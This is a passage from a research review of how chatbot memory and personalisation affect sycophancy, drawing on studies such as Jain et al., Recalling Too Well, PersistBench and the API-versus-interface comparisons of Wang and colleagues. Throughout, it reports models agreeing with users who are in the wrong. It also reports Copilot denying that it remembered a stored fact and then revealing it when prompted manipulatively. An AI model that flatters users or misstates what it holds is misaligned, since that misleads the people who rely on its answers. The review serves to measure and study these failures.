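GPT-4o labelled an answer as sycophantic only if the answer didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, its labels matched the majority label from three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

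Some of the "sycophantic" answers may have been fair, because the shortened posts lack details that could have made the poster look worse. In one post, someone comes home from work and wants a friend's guests to leave so that it's quiet. "You're not wrong" seems a reasonable reply. But all four conditions used the same posts, so this matters less when comparing them.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with unrelated text | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
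|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−1) | (+2) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | (+5) | (+3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | (−6) |

Changes in brackets are not statistically significant. The changes are in percentage points, although the paper gives them with a percent sign, such as "+45%" for Gemini. So Gemini's share of sycophantic answers rose from 30% to about 75%, not to 44%.

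The figures for the user's chats and the memory profile strictly apply only to participants who were neither men nor politically liberal, because the regression has separate terms for those groups. Weighting the terms by the number of participants in each group lowers Gemini's rise with a memory profile only slightly, to about 42 points, but doubles GPT 5.1's, from 3 points to about 6. A second regression, covering all the conditions, also gives a rise of 6 points for GPT 5.1, and in that regression the rise is significant. Memory probably did affect GPT 5.1, but much less than it affected Gemini or Claude.

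### Why a short profile had more effect than two weeks of chats

For Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, a profile of 20 sentences or fewer raised agreement far more than the conversations it came from. One likely reason is that the prompt accompanying the profile told the model to pick out the user's key personality traits and use them in its answer, whereas the chats came with no such request. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalise may matter more than the user's context.

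Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini did not agree significantly more with participants who rated the model's description of their personality as more accurate. Participants' gender and politics made no significant difference to how much any model agreed with them.

A researcher could test this explanation by giving the model someone else's profile for each participant, with the same instructions. If agreement rose just as much, the cause would be the instructions or the presence of any profile, not the information about the user. The study did not include this test, so the 45 points for Gemini combine the effect of the information with the effect of being told to use it.

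The content of the memory profiles could still matter in a way that accuracy ratings would not measure. When the researchers asked models to guess a participant's personality, one guess was "thoughtful, detail-oriented, and someone who values clarity". If the profiles were similarly positive, a model asked whether a user had behaved badly would start with evidence in that user's favour, whoever the user was.

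### Text that isn't about the user

The unrelated conversations came from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-generated exchanges, mostly about facts and writing tasks. They contained nothing about the participants, yet they made three of the five models more agreeable. The benchmark tests with simulated users in the 2025 field study had no such control.

For GPT 4.1 Mini, the unrelated text had about the same effect as the participants' own chats, so there is no sign that personal information contributed anything. For Gemini, unrelated text accounted for 9 of the 12 points. Llama's figures are harder to compare because long contexts often made it write nonsense, so the researchers excluded 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the participants' chats.

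The participants' chats made GPT 5.1 about 11 points more agreeable than unrelated text of the same length did. Comparing the chats only with no context would miss this difference, because the unrelated text made the model less agreeable, while the chats left it about as agreeable as before.

Someone who wants to know whether their history changes the advice they get should compare it with a session that has no history. A researcher who wants to know whether the personal content is responsible needs to compare it with other text of equal length. Even then, real chats also differ from UltraChat in topic and style, so personal information may not account for all of the 11 points.

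As with the sock puppets in the 2025 field study, short profiles are closer to what an account adds than full conversations are.

### Political mirroring

To test for perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration, taxes and abortion. Each participant saw two explanations per topic in random order, one written with the participant's chats in the model's context and one without. Participants rated, on a four-point scale, how close each explanation was to their own political views. To keep the survey short, the researchers left out the memory profiles and the unrelated text.

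Adding the chats did not significantly change the average rating for either model. The result depended on whether the model could work out the person's politics. The researchers had each model guess the participant's views. Participants rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. Claude sometimes declined to guess, for instance when a participant had discussed only statistics and professional emails.

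Participants rated explanations as closer to their views when the model had guessed more accurately about them. An explanation based on a very accurate guess scored about 0.4 points higher with Claude, and 0.25 with GPT 4.1 Mini, than one from a model that had declined to guess. Generous raters could produce some of this pattern, since a person who gives high marks might rate both the guess and the explanation highly. The researchers largely removed this problem by also measuring the gap between each participant's two ratings, which tended to be more positive where the model had understood the person better.

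Participants gave the two explanations different ratings 48% of the time, but their chats didn't necessarily cause all of those differences. In an example from the survey, one answer on election integrity proposes photo ID for voters and the other proposes paper ballots, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researchers did not have participants compare two answers written without context, so it is unknown how often the ratings would differ by chance alone.

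### When memory keeps the mistake and loses the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used questions that, unlike requests for advice about a quarrel, have an accepted answer. Its benchmark, MIST, contains 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree.

For each question, a language model generated a plausible mistake. Two models then generated an earlier conversation in which a user insisted on the mistake and an assistant politely corrected it. In one conversation, the user believes that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, when it actually pairs with thymine. Finally, a model answered the original question with either the full conversation in its context or only what a memory system had saved from it.

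The researchers tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which developers can add to their own chatbots. Their measure of sycophancy is

P(answer = the user's mistake | the answer without context was correct).

It counts only switches from the right answer to the user's particular wrong one, so other errors don't raise it. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
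|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row is presumably above zero because answers varied between runs, so it serves as a noise floor. On science, the memory systems raised sycophancy by only two or three points. On moral dilemmas, they raised it far more, and not only for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 16.2% to 69.8%.

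Much of this is due to what the systems saved. In one dilemma, a mother thinks her baby's nappy may need changing. Mem0 stored that the user was a busy mother who thought a change could wait if the baby wasn't upset, but not the assistant's point about the baby's skin. The model chose the right answer without context but switched to the wrong one when given this note.

The earlier conversation mattered too. When the assistant had criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, sycophancy on moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which also saves some of what the assistant says. With Mem0, it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. But if the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, because the user had stated the change of mind and Mem0 could record it.

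Memory could also correct the model. When the user had been right and the model's own answer was wrong, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led the model to the right moral answer about 87% of the time. That figure comes from only about ten dilemmas, because the model answered nearly all the others correctly without the notes. Still, it suggests that the model tended to follow the user's stored opinion, right or wrong.

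### How the wording of the prompt matters

Bensal and colleagues also tested the effect of the memory's content separately from that of the prompt presenting it. On moral dilemmas, saved notes in the usual memory prompt produced a sycophancy rate of 31.2%. Replacing the notes with the full conversation, but keeping the memory prompt, lowered the rate to 21.4%. Replacing the memory prompt with a minimal one lowered it further, to 12.6%. So the same conversation made the model more sycophantic when the prompt labelled it as memory.

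The researchers then tried three remedies on Mem0. They also checked whether each one harmed ordinary recall, using 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included when saving memories | 20.3% | 75.2% |
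| Summary of both sides instead of separate notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, although the rate was still about twice as high as with the full conversation. They took up roughly as much space as ordinary notes, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more text. Neither of the two better remedies is ready for use in a product. Including the assistant's replies made Mem0 attribute the assistant's view to the user, so its notes described a person with contradictory beliefs. The summaries had no way to update old information, which would become a problem as conversations accumulated.

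The test conditions were harsh because each memory store held notes from a single conversation, which was about the question the model had to answer. Mem0 typically supplied only one or two notes. In a real account, the same opinion might be one of hundreds of stored facts, and most questions would have nothing to do with it. The rates therefore show what can happen when a relevant opinion reaches the model without its correction, but they don't measure how often this happens to users.

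### Five days of relationship advice

More agreeable answers would do more harm if memory also made people rely on those answers more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how personalisation affects users, but did not measure sycophancy. They randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. One kept no information between sessions, one received a summary of the participant's earlier sessions, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

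The analysis covers 992 people who talked with the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. Participants in both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot seemed to know them. All three groups came to feel closer to it and to find it more competent and useful, about equally with and without personalisation. The groups did not differ in how much they regretted sharing information.

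To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants to list uses for a paperclip and offered them AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. Because the suggestions were the same for everyone and had nothing to do with the participant, the task can't show whether people are more likely to accept bad advice when it fits what they already believe.

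After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points (memory) and 0.39 points (questionnaire) on a seven-point scale. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, so it differed from the control only in its system prompt, which told it to personalise and how to do so. As with the memory profiles in the Reddit test, the instructions may have had an effect of their own.

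Willingness to act on the advice then rose in all groups, and fastest in the questionnaire group. The number of personal details shared rose fastest in the memory group, but those participants did not rate their conversations as more intimate than others did. After five days, the questionnaire group rated their comfort with asking human experts for advice 0.3 points higher than the control group did, on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a lot of information about the user may feel more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

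Apart from the result about human experts, these differences come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Five days of assigned topics may not show what happens to someone who consults the same chatbot for months.

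### How much of this applies to consumer accounts

Memory probably makes some consumer chatbots more agreeable in some conversations, but these experiments can't be used to estimate by how much. The researchers chose what went into the context, and each product selects and words its memories differently. Jain and colleagues could not test commercial memory because the API doesn't provide it. Their profiles covered only personality, whereas a ChatGPT memory may be about a camera or a trip to Singapore. Claude leaves politics out of its list of memory topics by default, which should limit how much its memory leads it to mirror users' political views.

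At least one consumer product has lost corrections as Mem0 did. The ChatGPT profile that Rehberger printed in 2025 left out the chatbot's replies, so if a user had recently argued for a mistaken belief, the next chat would have received the argument without any rebuttal from the chatbot. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its rebuilt memory includes both sides of a conversation.

The most direct evidence about a real product comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory made the problem worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because OpenAI also admits that its pre-release checks did not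 test for sycophancy.

OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing ChatGPT's system prompt before it restored the earlier model. API experiments without that prompt could therefore make a model look more or less sycophantic than it is in ChatGPT.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to product conditions by placing invented memories in a system prompt modelled on prompts that users had extracted from chatbots. The median failure rate among 18 models was 97% on the sycophancy tests and 53% on tests of whether memories from one part of life intruded on unrelated questions. However, the researchers had used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The rates show that current safeguards are easy to defeat, but ordinary users would see far fewer failures.

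*PersistBench* also includes questions that a model can answer well only by using the memories, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring them all. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly tests whether a system can tell when to ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it. In *PersistBench*, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both sycophancy and intrusion, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories. Newer models have since replaced both models in the main chatbots, and neither benchmark covers the newer ones.

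## Tests with accounts created for the purpose

Creating new accounts lets researchers control what the accounts contain, which they can't fully know when they borrow someone's long-used account. They can set up two accounts that differ in a single planted fact, so a reliable difference between the accounts' answers probably comes from that fact. This method also tests whether the real product stores the fact and in what words, which adding a memory to an API prompt does not.

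### Twin accounts in web search

The method comes from audits of search engines. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, extended a 2013 conference paper on how much Google personalised its results. To test whether a user's sex mattered, they created four accounts: one male, one "other" and two female. The second female account was a twin of the first, with the same profile and the same activity, so any difference between those two was noise. If *d* is the average difference between the results of two accounts, then

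effect of sex = *d*(male, female) − *d*(female, female twin).

The researchers sent each query from all the accounts at the same moment, using neighbouring IP addresses. They then waited 11 minutes before the next query, because one Google search could affect the results of another. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google added results about the chain in Hawaii.

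Nine of 22 machines that the researchers had rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia received British links, apparently because Google had wrongly located them in the UK. A researcher who missed this could have mistaken an effect of the IP address for an effect of the account.

The researchers also compared 200 real Google users with fresh accounts that ran the same searches in parallel. Results differed between a real user and a fresh account 11.7 percentage points more often than between two fresh accounts. For 100 Bing users, the figure was 15.8 points. These searches date from 2012 and 2013, so the figures don't describe Google or Bing today.

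To find the cause, the researchers ran 120 queries a day for 30 days from accounts they had created. Only logging in and the IP address had a measurable effect. The age and sex in the profile had none, and neither did a month of searches, clicks or browsing typical of a particular group. Some accounts searched for news 24 times a day and always clicked on the same news site, but the site did not rise in their results.

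The real accounts showed personalisation that the invented histories did not reproduce. Much of it on Google seemed to depend on location. Google gave real users results for their own areas even though all their searches went through the researchers' server, so it must have had other information about where they were. A lack of effect in an invented account is evidence about what the researchers put into it, but weaker evidence about accounts that people have used for years.

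Noise was also easier to measure in web search. Two identically configured browsers got almost the same set of Google results (average Jaccard index 0.998), although the order varied. Two chatbot answers to the same question can share far fewer words, so a chatbot test needs repeated answers from each account as well as a twin account.

### Political opinions in three ChatGPT accounts

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would infer a user's politics from four opinions. Their Republican persona put gun rights before gun control, opposed legal abortion and diversity programmes, and was concerned about vaccination. The Democratic persona held the opposite views, and neither persona named a party.

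The researchers tested GPT-4o under five conditions, using three accounts. Two accounts had memory on, one for each persona. They used the third, with memory off, for the other three conditions: a neutral user with no stated opinions, and each persona in turn through custom instructions. In each condition, they asked eight questions in new chats, such as "What are the 3 biggest problems in the world?", and repeated two of them, for 50 answers in all.

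The researchers had difficulty getting ChatGPT to save the opinions to memory. It saved nothing when they repeated the statements up to ten times. It saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion. For the Republican persona, 20 messages against diversity programmes and ten about vaccination also failed, and ChatGPT responded with counterarguments. The researchers then told it to remember both views. The two accounts therefore had very different chat histories as well as different opinions.

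Custom instructions produced the clearest contrasts. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing the border barriers and setting term limits for Congress to the Republican persona, and automatic voter registration and clean energy to the Democratic persona. None of the four opinions was about immigration or the climate, so ChatGPT seems to have inferred a wider political outlook. With memory, ChatGPT gave the Republican persona a milder answer that included supporting local businesses. Answers about recent science and the effects of climate change differed little between personas.

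The researchers read the answers closely and also measured how many words they shared. These are the average Jaccard indices for eight of the ten pairs:

| Answers compared | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Democratic (instructions) and neutral | 0.32 |
| Democratic (memory) and neutral | 0.31 |
| Democratic (memory) and Democratic (instructions) | 0.30 |
| Republican (instructions) and neutral | 0.26 |
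| Republican (memory) and neutral | 0.25 |
| Republican and Democratic (both memory) | 0.24 |
| Republican and Democratic (both instructions) | 0.24 |
| Republican (memory) and Republican (instructions) | 0.23 |

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take the top rows as a sign that ChatGPT's neutral answers lean left. The bottom row is harder to explain, because the two Republican versions had the least in common despite containing the same opinions. The researchers suggest that a left-leaning default makes the choice between memory and instructions matter more for a Republican.

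Chance could also explain it, because the study did not measure the noise floor and collected only one answer per condition for six of the eight questions. If two neutral answers to the same question overlap by anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, differences of a few hundredths mean very little. The two repeated questions give some idea of the noise. When the researchers asked for news stories on a second day, the same persona mostly got different stories, and the choice showed no link to politics.

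The accounts may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't choose. For one question, the Republican memory account got an answer in short paragraphs, while the Democratic and neutral answers had sections and bullet points. The researchers suspected that OpenAI was introducing a new answer style to accounts at different times. Wang and colleagues also warn that platforms may send accounts to different model variants without disclosing it. When they compared chat interfaces with the API, they kept every account on the same network and subscription tier, but this can't rule out hidden trials of new versions. This problem is less likely to affect the custom-instruction results, because both personas and the neutral user shared one account.

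### The same question with better controls

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, did repeat each test, but put the memories into a prompt rather than an account. Six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, choosing their sources from a fixed set of search results. Each model answered each question ten times without a memory and ten times with each of nine memories, which were one or two sentences long. Every answer with a memory was matched to one without, based on the same search results in the same order.

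One memory, that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, was a placebo. It had no detectable effect, so having a memory did not by itself explain the other results. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the first three cited sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect, which was not significant in the main comparison.

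All six models' sources leaned left without any memory, so they may have had less room to shift further left. This fits the ChatGPT study, where the Democratic answers were closest to the neutral ones. Professors in the United States tend to be Democrats and estate agents tend to be Republicans, but a memory of either occupation, a weaker clue to the user's politics, produced no significant shift. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher had a much larger effect, making that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources.

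### Checking what the account has stored

A tester who plants facts in a real account can't assume the chatbot has kept them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) checked this in June and July 2026 with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, choosing unusual values where they could so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. They revealed the attributes in chats, deleted the chats but kept the stored memory, and then looked for each attribute on the memory page and asked the chatbot about it.

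After ordinary chats, ChatGPT had stored 81% of the attributes, Copilot 40% and Claude 31%. When the researchers pasted in text containing words such as "remember", Copilot's share rose to 65%.

ChatGPT's high figure suggests that instructions for filling its memory go out of date quickly, because about a year earlier it had not saved a political opinion even after ten repetitions.

On average, the memory page showed about 20% less than the chatbots had stored, so reading it is not a sufficient check. Asking the chatbot what it remembers can also fail, as when Copilot denied remembering one persona's date of birth, then revealed it in response to a more manipulative prompt.

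The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five chatbots still revealed some attributes. The wait may have been too short for ChatGPT, since OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some deletions. Either way, a tester should not clear an account and reuse it for a second persona.

Jarin and colleagues asked directly about the planted facts, so their results show what an account can contain but not how it changes answers to ordinary questions.

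### Logged in against logged out

The most direct comparison of logged-in and logged-out answers comes from AdLift, a marketing agency with a commercial interest in the result. It helps brands appear in chatbots' recommendations, and its partner Tesseract sells software that tracks those recommendations. AdLift's *Logged In or Logged Out* (2026) sent more than 1,530 prompts about six industries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. Each prompt was submitted at the same time from a logged-in and a logged-out session. On average, the brands in the two answers overlapped by 90.4%.

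AdLift concludes that logging in hardly affects which brands a chatbot recommends, and that companies should strengthen their presence across the web, which is a service AdLift sells. Tracking software is also easier to sell if one set of answers can represent what every customer sees.

The measure makes a high figure likely. According to AdLift's *LLM Brand Consistency Research* (2026), the overlap is

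|*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|),

the number of shared brands divided by the number in the shorter list. Suppose the logged-out answer names three brands and the logged-in answer names the same three plus seven more. The overlap is 100%, while the Jaccard index is only 30%. AdLift also counted only brands from lists it had drawn up for each industry. If a user's history had led the chatbot to recommend an obscure local firm, the firm would probably not have counted.

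AdLift's result is compatible with SparkToro's finding, reported by Search Engine Journal, that chatbots almost never repeat a list of brands exactly, because AdLift's measure ignores whatever the longer list adds. For example, Perplexity's logged-out answers about business software were 54% shorter than its logged-in answers, yet the overlap between them was 97.7%.

AdLift reports no repeated runs under the same conditions, so it doesn't show how much answers vary by chance. If two logged-out answers also overlap by about 90%, logging in made no difference by this measure, whereas an overlap of 97% would mean it made some. Overlap also varied between pairs, falling below 70% in about one complete pair in eight.

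Nearly 300 of the pairs lacked at least one answer. AdLift discusses 26 of them, in which Perplexity answered a question about insurance only when the user was logged in. Most of these questions concerned prices, young drivers or claims. Logging in had a real effect here, but it looks like a restriction on anonymous visitors rather than an answer adapted to a particular user.

AdLift does not disclose how old its accounts were, what they contained or whether memory was on. These details matter more than the choice of measure. If an account is almost empty, the model receives nearly the same text as it would from a logged-out user, so the answers should be nearly the same too. The comparison would then show that logging in has little effect by itself, but not how a year of conversations would affect the answers.

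Some real users also have nearly empty accounts. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed data donated by more than 1,200 ChatGPT users and found saved memories for only 766 of them. The other third or so might well get much the same recommendations after logging out, unless chat-history memory or other account data made a difference.

Another marketing test suggests that relevant content in an account can affect AI recommendations. BuzzStream's *Personalization in AI Results with Garrett Sussman (iPullRank)* reports that after Sussman planted a single email mentioning a product, the product's visibility in recommendations rose from about 20% to 60%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of answers compared. With ten answers before and ten after, randomly shuffling the before and after labels would produce a gap that large about 17% of the time, but with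 50 of each, it would almost never happen.

No academic study seems to have repeated AdLift's comparison. In April 2026 the journalism magazine CJR (2026) could cite only a few recent papers that systematically tested chatbots' personalisation. The field study by Wang and colleagues is better documented than AdLift's comparison and used real accounts, but compared them with the API, not with logged-out sessions.

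### Thin histories and provider rules

Invented accounts usually contain much less information than real ones. The political personas had four opinions each, while participants with saved memories in the study by Dash and colleagues averaged about 32 entries. Testing an account with so little information could exaggerate the effect of one opinion and miss effects that depend on many small details together.

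New accounts on other platforms have a similar problem. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) compared TikTok accounts for users aged 16–17 and 20–21. The researchers gave each account a day of activity before collecting data, and kept the age gap small so that differences would reflect legal status and not generational tastes. A chatbot test could pair accounts the same way to study age settings.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make invented users less predictable. They had AI agents run 1,120 accounts on the social network X in November 2024. Each agent played one of 14 people and decided which posts to like and which authors to follow. Accounts for the same person followed the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. The researchers could then estimate

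Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π],

where *Y* is an outcome such as the share of political posts, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are two versions of what the platform sees, and π is the way the user behaves. A comparison of real older and younger users would change π as well, because the two groups behave differently.

Averaged over all 14 people, changing the age, gender or location mostly had no clear effect. But for individual personas, significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. A chatbot test with one Republican and one Democrat could likewise find an effect that doesn't hold for other Republicans and Democrats, or miss one that does.

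Providers' terms may restrict automated use or accounts with invented identities, and their security systems can interfere with testing. Jarin and colleagues had to log in by hand, solve CAPTCHAs and complete two-factor authentication before their software could take over. They dropped Grok because its bot detection prevented reliable testing. Morosini and colleagues, who worked with a law clinic, cite the US court decision in *Sandvig v. Barr* as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms. That case was about criminal liability, so a provider may still close the accounts. If it closes one account in a pair during a test, the tester has to start that pair again.

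## Chat interfaces with personalisation switched off, compared with the API

To measure how an account changes a chatbot's answers, researchers need to compare them with answers written without any information about the user. The API is the cheapest source of these, and the field study of 800 users used it. But this comparison isolates the account's effect only if the API answers as the chatbot would with personalisation off. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured how closely the two match.

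AI companies have made a similar point after doing badly in tests. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier test of election answers that used the API. Meta and Google responded that they expected their chatbots to best reflect their work on accurate voter information, and Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that Anthropic objected similarly to a test before the 2026 US midterms. The nonprofit that ran the test said the web version of Claude had given comparable results.

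### The same questions by two routes

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. Between March and May 2026, they asked each system each question five times through the website and five times through the API.

The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six cover general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense. Testing through a website is slow, so the researchers used only 858 of the questions from these six. The other three benchmarks cover social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy.

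The researchers created five new accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise (a plan for organisations), three on Claude Pro and three on Google AI Pro. They then tried to remove every difference between the chat interfaces and the API except the product itself.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, chat history and other personalisation settings off | Stored information about the user | Signals that no setting controls |
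| New browser profile for each session, new chat for each question | Old cookies and earlier conversation | The login, which lasted for a whole run |
| One network, and one plan per provider | Differences due to the connection or subscription | Hidden routing of accounts to different model versions |
| Tools off, or for Gemini an instruction not to search | Search results that only one route receives | Gemini may ignore the instruction |
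| Each question sent by both routes within seconds | Model updates between the two answers | Different versions running at the same time |
| Formatting removed, same scoring for both | Scores that depend on layout | Filters that change an answer before it reaches the browser |

The software typed each prompt into the chat box because one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.

Providers don't disclose exactly which model version produces each chat answer, so the researchers matched chat and API models by their published names. If a provider runs a different version on its website, part of the gap between chat and API answers comes from the difference in models. The researchers also could not see whether a provider had enrolled an account in an experiment on its users, or how its servers handled each request.

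### Less accurate and less consistent

The API scored higher than the chat interface for all seven systems, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The table also shows repeat agreement, which is how often two answers to the same question were both right or both wrong.

| System | API's lead in accuracy (points) | Repeat agreement, API | Repeat agreement, interface |
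|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Average repeat agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the interface. Two answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking disagreed 3.5% of the time through the API but 9.1% of the time in ChatGPT. A tester who measured the noise floor through the API could therefore mistake ordinary variation in ChatGPT for personalisation. Some of the extra variation may come from differences between accounts, because the researchers spread the five interface runs across several of them.

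The largest gap was on the sycophancy benchmark, which presents each quarrel twice, once from the person in the right and once from the person in the wrong. A model fails if it tells both that they did nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% through the chat interface, a difference of 28.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash Fast had a 19-point gap on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 Thinking had a gap of the same size on WinoGrande, a test of which word fits a sentence, scoring 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT.

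The sycophancy benchmark accounts for a good part of the average. Across the other eight benchmarks, the API's lead was about 2.3 points.

The API sometimes scored lower than the chat interface. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in ChatGPT on the bias benchmark and about 3 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a described scene continues. The difference was significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, but its direction varied. Subtracting 3.4 points from an API score is therefore a poor way to predict the chatbot's score.

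Wang and colleagues compare the gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking with the average difference of 4.5 points between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, both used through the API without extended reasoning. The comparison is useful only as a guide to the size of the gap. Using the chat interface isn't like going back to an older, worse model, because GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks without extended reasoning.

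### Can API settings reproduce the chatbot?

A researcher could still use the API if the right settings made it behave like the chatbot. The most obvious setting to try is the system prompt, which the plain API calls lacked. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts for five of the systems before each question.

Repeat agreement for these systems fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's level. Their accuracy didn't move reliably towards the interface's. The paper reports an average absolute gap of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging the 45 differences it lists gives 3.8 and 4.2 points instead, so the gap doesn't shrink by that calculation.

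The prompts did change the answers, sometimes by a lot. These are the shares of pairs on which each system passed the sycophancy test:

| System | API | API with system prompt | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

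The prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking close to ChatGPT's result, but it moved Claude Opus 4.6 in the wrong direction and made Gemini more sycophantic than its app. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could explain more of the gap than this test suggests.

The researchers also tested four models on two benchmarks while varying temperature and top-p, a setting that limits the model to its more probable next tokens. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering made a significant difference of 2.2 points in one combination out of eight. Neither benchmark measured sycophancy, where the gaps were largest, so these settings might matter more there.

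### Differences between accounts

If a provider sends accounts to different model versions, the gap could depend on which accounts the researchers used. To check this, Wang and colleagues asked three accounts per provider 200 questions about social bias, three times each.

The Claude and Gemini accounts scored within about a point of each other. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 93.8% and 90.7%. That 3.2-point spread is nearly as large as the average gap between the API and the interface. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.08 and concludes that the accounts did not differ reliably.

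This conclusion is probably too reassuring for ChatGPT. The test assumes that each account received a different random set of questions, but all three received the same 200. Hard questions were hard for every account, so chance alone would produce smaller differences between accounts than the test assumes. A rough calculation that allows for this, based on how often ChatGPT repeated its answers, puts the *p*-value well below 0.05, so one of the accounts may have received a different version.

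The paper appears inconsistent in two places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 84% in the account check but 93.1% on the same benchmark in the main results. The lower figure matches Claude Haiku's score, so the result may have been mislabelled or the wrong model may have answered. The paper's methods section also describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes the bias questions as following one another in a single conversation. This second inconsistency probably matters little, because sending each question in a fresh request gave almost the same scores (83.1% instead of 84.0% for Haiku, and 93.7% instead of 93.9% for ChatGPT).

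The accounts also cover only one plan per provider. Most ChatGPT users don't have an Enterprise account, and a provider may route requests from other plans differently.

### Logged out and in Temporary Chat

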